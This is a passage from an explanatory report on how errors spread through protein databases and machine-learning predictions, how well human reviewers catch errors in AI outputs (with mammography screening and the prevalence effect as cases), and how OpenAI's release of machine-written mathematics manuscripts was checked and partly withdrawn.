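### A laboratory test of one enzyme class

Rembeza and Engqvist tested the labels by making the proteins and measuring what they did. They chose the enzyme class EC 1.1.3.15, whose number is a standard code for its reaction. Enzymes in this class use oxygen to oxidise a group of small acids that includes lactate. The labels came from BRENDA, an enzyme database that takes experimental data from the literature and predicted labels from UniProt.

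In 2017, BRENDA listed 1,058 different sequences in this class, but experiments supported only 17 of them. More than 90% of the sequences came from bacteria, although 14 of the 17 came from eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The 17 were a poor match for most of the proteins that had inherited their label, and 79% of the sequences were less than 25% identical to the nearest of the 17.

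The team selected 122 sequences to cover the variety in the class and had bacteria produce the proteins. Only 65 were soluble, and the team could not test the others.

| Proteins tested | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With the domain found in all known members of the class | 24 | 14 active as expected, 10 inactive |
| Without that domain | 41 | 6 active on only one of six test substances, the rest inactive or inconsistent |

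Further tests identified four other activities among the mislabelled proteins. Rembeza and Engqvist conclude from the laboratory results and the missing domain that at least 78% of the class had the wrong label. That figure is the percentage of all sequences in the class that lack the domain, so it depends on the tested proteins being typical of the rest. They acknowledge that a protein may have been inactive because it had folded badly in the laboratory. This matters less for the 78% figure because proteins without the domain also differ greatly from every known member of the class.

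By 2019 the class had grown from 1,058 to 1,659 sequences, not counting duplicates and fragments, while the number with the usual domain had fallen by 11. The estimated share of wrong labels rose to 87%. *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN* describes a later check in which a machine-learning tool relabelled both sets of sequences. In that check, 86% of the 2017 set and 90% of the 2019 set did not receive the expected label. This supports the earlier result, but a classifier's failure to assign a label is weaker evidence than a laboratory test, and the labels it assigned instead could also be wrong.

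Rembeza and Engqvist suggest that one group of proteins inherited its label from an enzyme that its discoverers had mistaken for an oxidase. Another group may have entered the class when a separate class was merged into it. For each of the four other activities they confirmed, they found a published paper describing a related protein with the same activity. Only one of those papers had led UniProt to correct an entry.

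To see whether other enzyme classes had the same problem, the researchers compared each of about 5.3 million sequences in BRENDA with the nearest experimentally studied enzyme in the same class. Nearly 18% were less than 25% identical to that enzyme, which is too little to safely assume the same function. Among lipases, which are used in detergents, the share was 54.7%. Some of these suspicious labels may be correct, since quite different proteins can carry out the same reaction and the databases do not list every experiment.

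### A model trained on database labels

Machine-learning models could find functions that copying labels between similar proteins misses, but they learn from many of the same labels. In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025) checked the functions that one such model, DeepECTransformer, predicted for 453 proteins of unknown function in the bacterium *E. coli*. The experts compared each prediction with the scientific literature and several databases.

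| Verdict | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already listed the function | 136 | 30.0% |
| Correct, but less precise than UniProt | 27 | 6.0% |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 | 0.7% |
| Uncertain | 42 | 9.3% |
| Wrong according to published evidence | 119 | 26.3% |
| Wrong repeats of the same label | 126 | 27.8% |

The model was right in 36.6% of cases, but mostly where the answer was already available. In 121 cases UniProt had exactly the same reaction code, and 87% of those codes were in the version of UniProt used to train the model. Excluding the 163 predictions in the first two rows leaves 290, of which 3 were correct and 245 wrong. An organisation that tested a model on outputs resembling its training data would get a very misleading idea of how it performs on new ones.

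Some of the errors would have been obvious to a biologist. The model labeled one protein as the enzyme that makes mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* does not produce. It labeled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, although none resembled one and experiments had already shown that 8 had other functions. de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues think the model defaults to labels that are common in its training data when it cannot distinguish between proteins.

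Another 42 errors involved paralogs, which are related proteins that arose by gene duplication and may since have taken on different functions. The model often predicted the right general type of reaction but the wrong substance. Labels copied from similar proteins contain the same kind of mistake, and most functions in UniProt are inferred computationally, so the model may have learned some of these errors from its training data. The study did not trace individual errors to wrong training labels, so it cannot show how many came from copied labels rather than the model's limitations.

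The team also estimated which parts of each protein had influenced the model. A few amino acids stood out in correct predictions, often ones known to matter for the reaction, while the influence was close to zero everywhere in wrong predictions. This difference might provide a useful score for deciding which predictions to send to experts, but the team compared averages for groups of predictions and did not test how well the pattern identifies individual errors.

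Even a laboratory result can mislead. The developers of DeepECTransformer tested three of its predictions and reported that all three proteins had the predicted activity. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues accept one prediction, consider one uncertain and reject the third, for a protein called YciO. YciO carried out the predicted reaction in a test tube, but about 20,000 times more slowly than the enzyme known to do that job, and it could not replace that enzyme in living cells.

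### Two copied mistakes

Proving that a wrong label was copied is usually difficult, because two programs can make the same mistake independently. The misspelling "Putaitve", mentioned earlier, is useful evidence because it has nothing to do with biology. Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, grouped the 99 proteins with this misspelling by similarity. Sixty-two fell into eight families, as one would expect if software had copied the whole description from one protein to its relatives.

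Six of the eight families came from a single genome project, so much of the copying may have happened within that project rather than through a long chain of databases. The other 37 entries belonged to no family of that size, and some may contain the same typing error by coincidence. The misspelling shows that software copies descriptions without anyone reading them closely, but it is weak evidence of how often a wrong function spreads.

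Promponas and colleagues also traced an error that changed the meaning of the entries. In May 2010, a fungal protein entered the databases as a combination of two unrelated proteins, the enzyme aconitase and a component of the nuclear pore. The combination was probably an artefact of assembling the genome from short fragments. Between November 2012 and April 2014, four real pore proteins from other fungi entered the databases with the label "aconitase", although they did not resemble that enzyme. A curator who checked only the label of the first entry could easily have missed the problem, because the sequence was wrong.

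### What UniProt has changed

UniProt has responded to the growing volume mainly by shrinking its unreviewed tier. In June 2025, UniProt's *Capturing the Diversity of Life* announced that the database would keep unreviewed proteins only if they belonged to a reference proteome, with a few exceptions. A proteome is the full set of proteins encoded by one genome, and a reference proteome is the one that best represents its species, though species with very varied genomes can have several. UniProt also keeps all of Swiss-Prot and any unreviewed entries with important extra evidence, such as an experimentally determined structure.

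Software chooses the references by grouping similar proteins within a species and then grouping proteomes that share at least half of those protein groups. It favours complete, high-quality proteomes and excludes contaminated genomes. UniProt expected the change to cover 34% more species with 43% fewer proteins. It argues that searches will be easier and that it can annotate the remaining proteins better.

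The removal ran from release 2025_04 to 2026_02, somewhat later than planned. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, found that 125.9 million entries had last appeared in 2025. Of the 200 million present on 20 January 2026, UniProt had marked another 58.8 million for removal. Removing these leaves about 141 million entries and, with no additional reviews, raises the reviewed share to roughly one in 245.

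The change doesn't necessarily lower the error rate either. A proteome can be complete and represent its species well even if many of its proteins are labeled with the wrong function. Removing near-duplicates eliminates many copies of the same wrong label, but also copies of correct labels. An audit would have to compare the proteins UniProt kept with those it removed to find out whether the remaining tier is more accurate.

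The removed sequences remain in UniParc, UniProt's archive, but without the same detailed annotation. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder warn that this makes them harder to find, especially for less-studied organisms. UniProt retained 62.5% of eukaryotic entries but only 22.6% of entries from archaea, a group of microbes that includes many species known only from environmental samples. The removal also makes data harder to trace, because older studies may cite entries that are no longer in the main database. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder want UniProt to publish a record of what happened to each entry in every release.

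UniProt also encourages researchers to report missing information, which a curator reviews before publication. By 2024 it had received 3,967 submissions covering 3,504 proteins, a tiny number compared with the size of the database. The UniProt Consortium is testing language models that would write first drafts for curators or the relevant papers' authors to check. The consortium describes ProtNLM as accurate, but this claim still needs an independent audit. The database audits by Schnoes, Jones and Rembeza and their colleagues used entries from before ProtNLM, and the *E. coli* study examined a different model.

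None of these studies took a random sample from the whole unreviewed tier, so they cannot give its overall error rate. A random sample of 400 entries would be enough for a useful estimate, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points if 30% of the labels were wrong. But testing 400 proteins in the laboratory would be expensive. At the success rate in Rembeza and Engqvist's study, researchers would have to produce about 750 proteins to get 400 they could test, and they would need suitable tests for many different functions. Reviewing the existing evidence would be cheaper. de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues reached a verdict on 411 of their 453 predictions this way. But *E. coli* is among the most thoroughly studied organisms, so experts would have to leave many more cases open in a sample from the whole database.

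## Trials and experiments with human reviewers

Curators choose what to review in protein databases, so audits of those databases cannot fully separate the effect of review from the effect of that choice. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning cases to treatments at random. The strongest test of tiering in everyday practice is a Swedish trial of breast screening.

### One radiologist or two

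In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could decide which mammograms need two readers. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*. An organisation could sort AI outputs in the same way, although the mammograms in the trial were not produced by AI.

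The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives the detection rates and reports that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

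| Measure | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find but a doctor diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. It is the closest equivalent here to an error in a released output. The trial's target was an interval cancer rate with AI support at most 20% higher than under double reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its target because the upper end was below 1.20. It did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because a difference this large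 could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41).

The rise in sensitivity has stronger statistical support (p = 0.031), but it came mostly from extra cancers found at screening. With nearly 53,000 women in each group, AI-supported reading found about 74 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Without AI support, most of the extra cancers would therefore have gone undetected during the follow-up period. Later screening would probably have found many of them, and some might never have caused symptoms. The expert panel considers the benefit real because most of the extra cancers were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. The extra detection did not bring many more false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of 80,033 women in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of women with AI support and 2.0% without it, with a false-positive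 rate of 1.5% in both groups.

MASAI supports using fewer readings per examination, but at least one radiologist still read every examination. If each examination got one or two readings, a 44% reduction from two readings each means that about 12% got two. In the running example, this design would need about 112,000 reviews instead of 200,000, but the experts have time for only 5,000.

Leaving the low-scoring examinations unread would be a much bigger change. *Performance across different versions* tested the software on past examinations. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, so radiologists who read only the top-scoring examinations would have missed the other 12.9%. With a newer version, they would have missed 6.5%. But the newer version gave the top score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the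 older one, so the update helped mainly with cancers that radiologists were already finding.

The trial also cannot show how much of the result came from tiering. According to Lund University, the software marked suspicious areas in the images as well as choosing how many radiologists would read them. The marks may have helped a single radiologist find cancers that two would have missed without them.

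### How well people check AI suggestions

Screening with two radiologists found only 73.8% of the cancers in the MASAI control group. Some of the other cancers were probably not yet visible, so this figure understates how well the radiologists read the mammograms. In an experiment, researchers can plant the errors themselves, so they know that every error is present and detectable.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people in the United States check figures on greenhouse gas emissions. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to accept or reject each value. The researchers had written the values themselves to control where the errors were. They counted only the last seven tables, where four values were wrong and three were right.

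Participants judged about two thirds of these values correctly. Rejecting every value would have been correct 57% of the time. Participants caught some types of error far more often than others.

| Error in the suggested value | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelled or invented number | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or emissions category | about 77% |
| Number that breaks the rules on what counts | 31% |

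Participants could catch the first two types by comparing the value with the table, but the third required them to understand the reporting rules. One correct value also looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction, and only 21% of participants accepted it. At a catch rate of 31%, the threshold in the cost rule rises from 6.25% to about 16%. Many outputs that seem worth reviewing would therefore not be worth the time of a reviewer who lacks the right knowledge.

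Beck and colleagues randomly varied three features of the task. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected one. The extra work made them more reluctant to reject values, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics. Requiring corrections is therefore a poor choice where a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the outputs and another correct the rejected ones.

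The other two changes made no meaningful difference. Participants did equally well whether the first three values were all correct or all wrong, so early errors did not make them warier. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% did not improve accuracy either. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, and it could not have helped anyone learn the reporting rules.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Participants who had expressed more scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct values. But the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that affect performance, and only 1,230 of the participants had completed the survey. Beck and colleagues warn that AI researchers, who tend to view AI favourably,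 may miss errors when they evaluate their own systems.

### When the suggestion becomes the answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could not measure how much the suggestions changed people's judgments. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) included such a group.

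In one experiment, 410 people labelled quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston by theme, such as reasons for getting vaccinated against COVID-19. Five people labelled each quote. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by a language model, either as text or already highlighted on the form. The table compares the results for 200 New York quotes for which GPT-4 supplied the suggestions.

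| Measure | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| Overlap between GPT-4's labels and those chosen by at least three of five people | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| Overlap when all five people had to agree | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score, with the majority's labels as the answer key | 0.47 | 0.79 |

People who saw the suggestions took longer than those who did not, possibly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. The experiment therefore cannot show that suggestions slow people down. Those who saw them felt more confident in their work. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others, so they had not stopped paying attention altogether.

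The F1 score combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4's score rose by 0.32, although its labels had not changed, because the people who made the answer key had seen those labels as suggestions and their key then agreed with them more. The same thing happened with Llama 3.1, another language model, whose score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The suggestions also changed what people found in the conversations. With suggestions, they found 19 quotes in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, compared with four without them.

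These themes are open to interpretation, so some of the new labels may have been improvements. Even then, the reviewers' agreement with the model would no longer be evidence that the model is accurate. Five reviewers who agree after seeing the same suggestion also provide much less evidence than five who agree independently.

An audit has the same weakness if the auditors can see the automated judge's verdicts. In the earlier example of prediction-powered inference, the judge flagged 2.2% of the audit sample and the experts found 1.5% wrong, which gave a corrected estimate of 1.3% for the tier. If seeing the flags had led the experts to mark 2.0% as wrong, the estimate would have been 1.8%, and the judge would have appeared much more accurate than it is.

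Both experiments used people recruited online, who worked for less than about an hour. Schroeder and colleagues note that experts may be harder to sway. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are also old models now. A newer model would probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so a larger share of its errors might be the kind that only 31% of Beck and colleagues' participants caught.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

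People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is now known as the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported it in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* and related it to searches for knives in luggage and tumours in mammograms. In an artificial baggage-screening task cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed four times as many targets when 1% of the bags contained one as when half did.

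Signal detection theory distinguishes two possible causes. People may become worse at telling targets from other items, or they may require more evidence before reporting one. Suppose a reviewer has some level of suspicion about each output and flags those above a threshold. If suspicion has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 2 units higher for wrong outputs, the threshold determines how many errors the reviewer misses.

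| Threshold, in units above the average correct output | Correct outputs flagged | Wrong outputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 31% |
| 2.0 | 2% | 50% |

The reviewer distinguishes correct from incorrect outputs equally well in all three rows. When errors are rare and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, a higher threshold makes sense because most suspicions are false. It does harm when missing an error is much worse than taking a second look at a correct output.

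Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that the threshold for reporting a target rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average when targets were rare, while the ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable difference from novices. The true effect is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones, a common sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

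Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session, where half of the cases had cancer. The hospital's radiologists had missed a much higher share of the cancers during routine work than these six did. The session differed from routine work in other ways, so the difference in cancer prevalence may not explain the whole gap.

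The effect does not appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. In some laboratory tasks, people may also press the "no target" button out of habit, which is less likely when reviewers must write a verdict.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Each correct "no" confirms that targets are rare. Most reviewers of AI outputs don't get immediate feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the problem for them. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people stretched it to include more items, the opposite of the usual effect. Searching a long proof for a mistake resembles visual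 search, but deciding whether a label fits resembles sorting. When errors are rare, reviewers may therefore miss more of them when checking proofs and raise more false alarms when checking labels.

### What prevalence does to each tier

Escalation changes how often reviewers see errors. In the running example, 3% of all outputs are wrong, compared with 36% of the 5,000 sent to the experts based on the score. If reviewers respond to prevalence as people do in visual search, they will catch a larger share of errors in this queue than in a random selection. The benefit of ranking would then be greater than in the earlier calculations, which used the same catch rate for both.

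An audit of the unreviewed tier has the opposite problem, since only 1.26% of the tier's outputs are wrong. Suppose the experts catch 80% of the errors in the escalated queue but only 60% of those in the audit. They would then find errors in 0.76% of the audited outputs, which implies about 720 errors in the tier, when there are about 1,200. Correcting for an 80% catch rate would raise the estimate to only about 900. An organisation therefore needs to measure the catch rate under audit conditions.

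A better generator could make the audit less reliable, because auditors may miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. The measured error rate would then fall faster than the true one.

Reviewers may miss rare kinds of error even in an escalated queue full of errors. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from millions of searches and found that people are highly prone to miss exceedingly rare items. They note that about 0.5% of mammograms show cancer of some kind, but one specific sign of breast cancer appears in fewer than 0.05%. If nearly all the errors in a queue are wrong numbers, reviewers may become good at finding them and still miss an occasional invented source.

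### Planting known errors

An organisation can make errors less rare for reviewers by adding outputs it knows to be wrong to the ones they check. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags and notifies screeners when they have spotted one. Airports use it mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also improve the search for real ones. Students looked for a T among Ls or an O among Qs, with each target present in 10% of the ordinary displays. In some blocks, the researchers added 50 displays, each containing a target, to 150 ordinary ones. The table shows the share of targets found in the ordinary displays.

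| Experiment and target | Without planted targets | With planted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Eye-tracking experiment (32 people), both targets | 68.0% | 75.6% |
| Feedback experiment (81 people), both targets | 68.7% | 74.4% |
| Feedback experiment, target planted often | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| Feedback experiment, target planted rarely | 66.9% | 69.9% |

The three-point gain in the last row could be due to chance. In another experiment, the researchers planted only one of the two targets, and people did not get better at finding the other. Eye movements suggest a reason, because with planted targets people looked first at shapes that resembled the target they had seen most often. An organisation that plants only wrong numbers should therefore not expect its reviewers to find more faulty arguments.

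Planting did not increase false alarms in these experiments, but the letters were so easy to tell apart that false alarms were rare anyway. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also increased false alarms. Results from medical images are less encouraging, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

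Planted errors also take time away from real outputs. At the rate Becker and colleagues used, a quarter of all reviews would go to planted errors, or 1,250 of the 5,000 in the running example. If the experts skipped the 1,250 lowest-ranked outputs in the escalated queue, and one in ten of those was wrong, they would see 1,675 real errors instead of 1,800. Even if planted errors raised their catch rate from 68.7% to 74.4%, they would catch only about 1,246 real errors instead of 1,237. The increase in catch rate would probably be smaller in a queue where 36% of outputs are already wrong.

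Planting known errors makes more sense in an audit, where errors are rare and the organisation needs to know the auditors' catch rate. Suppose it mixes 100 known errors with 400 randomly drawn outputs. If the auditors find 70 of the planted errors, their catch rate is about 70%, give or take 9 points. If they also mark 1.0% of the real outputs as wrong, the corrected error rate is about 1.4%, assuming no false alarms. The planted errors have to be as hard to find as natural ones, and the organisation must remove them before release.

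Instructions and rewards can also help, within limits. Becker and colleagues describe a study in which people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was present. The prevalence effect disappeared, but it returned in a later study when people then had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. Experts could use the first step to pick out the most doubtful output in a batch, but the yes-or-no decision would still be vulnerable to the prevalence effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards for different targets improved the detection of rare ones. The bonus that failed in Beck and colleagues' experiment rewarded overall accuracy, so it gave participants no special reason to avoid misses.

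### Independent verdicts and second readers

Reviewers can't anchor on an AI's answer if they record their own verdict before seeing it. Schroeder and colleagues' results suggest this could make a large difference, since majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's only 40% of the time when people worked alone and more than 80% when they saw its suggestions. But the study measured agreement, so it can't show how many errors independent verdicts would prevent.

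In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish screening study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the two radiologists and the AI together did better than conventional reading. But the AI was also an extra reader, so the study does not show how much of the improvement came from hiding its result from the radiologists.

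A second human reader should help most when the two readers miss different errors. If each catches 80% of errors independently, together they catch 96%. If each catches 31%, as with the rule-based errors in Beck and colleagues' experiment, together they catch 52% at best, and fewer if both lack the same knowledge. Becker and colleagues cite one laboratory study in which a second searcher reduced the prevalence effect and another in which one did not.

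The cost rule also applies to a second review. In the running example, the experts catch 1,440 of the 1,800 errors they see. Of the 3,560 outputs they pass as correct, 360, or about 10%, are wrong. If a second reader catches 80% of those errors, the threshold is 6.25%, so a second review is worthwhile. But the errors left after one review are probably harder to catch. If the second reader catches only 31% of them, the threshold rises to about 16% and the review costs more than it saves.

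### Limits on workload

These experiments provide little direct support for limiting how much each person reviews, although doing so seems sensible. None of them randomly varied how many outputs a person had to review in a day. In Beck and colleagues' regression analysis, participants who took longer missed fewer errors and raised more false alarms, but slower participants may have been more careful people. Beck and colleagues also acknowledge that ten tables may be too few for fatigue to appear.

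Giving people more time for each decision has not solved the prevalence problem either. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which people had to wait before responding and still missed more of the rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between tasks with and without time limits, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

In the MASAI trial, radiologists did 44% less reading without a loss of sensitivity, but they also had the software's marks to help them. An organisation could test a workload limit more directly by randomly assigning reviewers to shorter or longer queues, planting the same known errors in both, and comparing catch rates in the first and last hours of the day.

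## A release of 722 machine-written mathematics manuscripts

Experts have to check a protein label against the literature or in the laboratory. Mathematicians have a stronger option, because a computer can check a proof line by line if someone writes it in a suitable language. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Fewer than half of the main results had passed such a check.

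### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, explains its reasons and methods. Most of the figures come from the public repository where the company posted the manuscripts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* summarises the repository. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation, which it had expanded because the model had reached the top of the scale on the company's existing mathematics tests. Most results came from one fixed procedure, and the average result took as much computing as ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, uses in three hours of thinking.

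The 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results. A family can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and 216 do not. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives a rougher figure from a company representative, who said the company released about half of the results without full verification.

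Some of the claims would be major advances if correct. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Another manuscript claims a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians had not confirmed either result when the manuscripts were released.

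OpenAI published the 722 manuscripts it considered significant enough, and how far readers should trust them depends partly on what happened with the other problems. Suppose the model correctly solved 400 of the 4,000 problems. If it also wrote a false but convincing proof for 1% of the other 3,600, and OpenAI published those too, 36 of 436 published results would be wrong, or about 8%. If it did so for 3%, 108 of 508 would be wrong, or about 21%. A Lean check would catch such proofs, but most of the main results did not have one.

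OpenAI published statistics on how many problems it had tried. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants it to publish the unsolved problems too, which the company says number in the thousands. Other mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions were so specific that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. A model that selects its own questions may choose more of the ones it can answer, which would make its success rate a poor guide to how well it does on other people's problems.

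### What a Lean check covers

In Lean, an author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the proof, or on how persuasive the accompanying text is.

Lean allows authors to leave a placeholder where a proof is missing or to add their own axioms. But it can also list every assumption behind a theorem, so a reader can rule out both in a few minutes. After that, a logical gap in the formal proof would require a bug in Lean's kernel, which is very unlikely.

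The formal theorem may still differ from the one in the manuscript. Lean's main library defines 1 divided by 0 as 0, so a formal statement about fractions can cover division by zero, which most readers would assume it excludes. A more serious mistake would be to add a condition that no object satisfies. Lean would then accept a proof that every object meeting the condition has some property, because there can be no counterexample. Only someone who knows what the theorem is supposed to mean is likely to notice.

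The check also applies only to what its author has formalised. A Lean proof of a family's main result does not cover the consequences in companion manuscripts unless those consequences have formal proofs too.

People have to judge whether a result matters. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. If he meant one of the 30, that is far below the 12 or 13 expected from the overall share of 42%. Lean proofs would then probably protect some fields much less than others, and the overall share would be a poor guide to the number theory manuscripts.

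Humans also need to check that manuscripts credit earlier work, as a previous release had shown. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results on long-standing open problems. Each result came with a machine-checkable formal proof, according to noze's company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Experts who read the nearly 250 pages told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade, a claim that could be wrong even if every formal proof was valid.

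When a result has a Lean proof, experts in a tiered review can skip the argument and spend their time on the statement, its definitions and the citations. Suppose this takes 4 hours, while checking a full research proof takes 80.

| Main results | Number | Assumed hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a Lean proof | 156 | 4 | 624 |
| Without a Lean proof | 216 | 80 | 17,280 |

The total is about ten years of full-time work for one person, nearly all of it on the results without a Lean proof. These hours are guesses, and real proofs vary enormously. The model would have needed about 1,100 hours to produce all 372 main results at three hours each.

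Formalising the rest might take much less effort than having people read it. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to solve a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours, about a fifth as long, to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Other results may be harder to formalise, especially in fields where nobody has yet written the basic definitions in Lean.

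### The sign error

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, less than 24 hours after posting them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the cause was a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The reasoning from that construction to the results in those two manuscripts may have been sound.

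A Lean check of the faulty argument would have stopped all three manuscripts. The two dependent ones could have passed only by assuming the faulty result, and Lean would have listed that assumption.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. It described the changes as repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and one updated citation. Infobae, citing The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, describes some of the corrected errors as serious enough to invalidate a paper's conclusions. Both descriptions can be true, since repairing a proof may mean fixing a small slip or replacing an argument that failed completely.

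Accounts differ on who found the sign error. The same Infobae article, relying on Scientific American, credits experts but does not say whether they worked for OpenAI. Fakti reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit. OpenAI's audit probably did find the error, although the main evidence is the company's word. No account names an outside mathematician as the finder, and OpenAI had already traced the two dependent manuscripts and revised 14 others by the time Retraction Watch published its article on 8 October. If the audit did find the error, it was still under way when the manuscripts were released.

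Infobae still counted three withdrawals on 29 November, or 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts. Including revised manuscripts brings the share to 2.4%. Neither figure is an error rate, because nobody drew the manuscripts at random or reported how many had been fully checked. Few people can judge any one of these proofs, so an error in an obscure manuscript could go unnoticed for years. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

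Auditing a random sample would give a better answer. If experts checked about 50 of the 216 unformalised main results, chosen at random, and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that the error rate in that group is below about 5%. At 80 hours per result, the audit would take 4,000 hours, or a little over two years of one person's work. That is a lot to ask of volunteers, though far less work than checking everything.

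OpenAI follows good provenance practice when it corrects manuscripts. It records each correction as a new version, keeps the earlier versions public, and attaches a notice to withdrawn manuscripts explaining the gap. Readers who have built on a manuscript can therefore see what changed.

### Millions of implications without added error

Inference does not always make a collection less reliable. The Equational Theories Project, which the mathematician Terence Tao started in 2024, inferred millions of results from a small number of proofs without adding errors.

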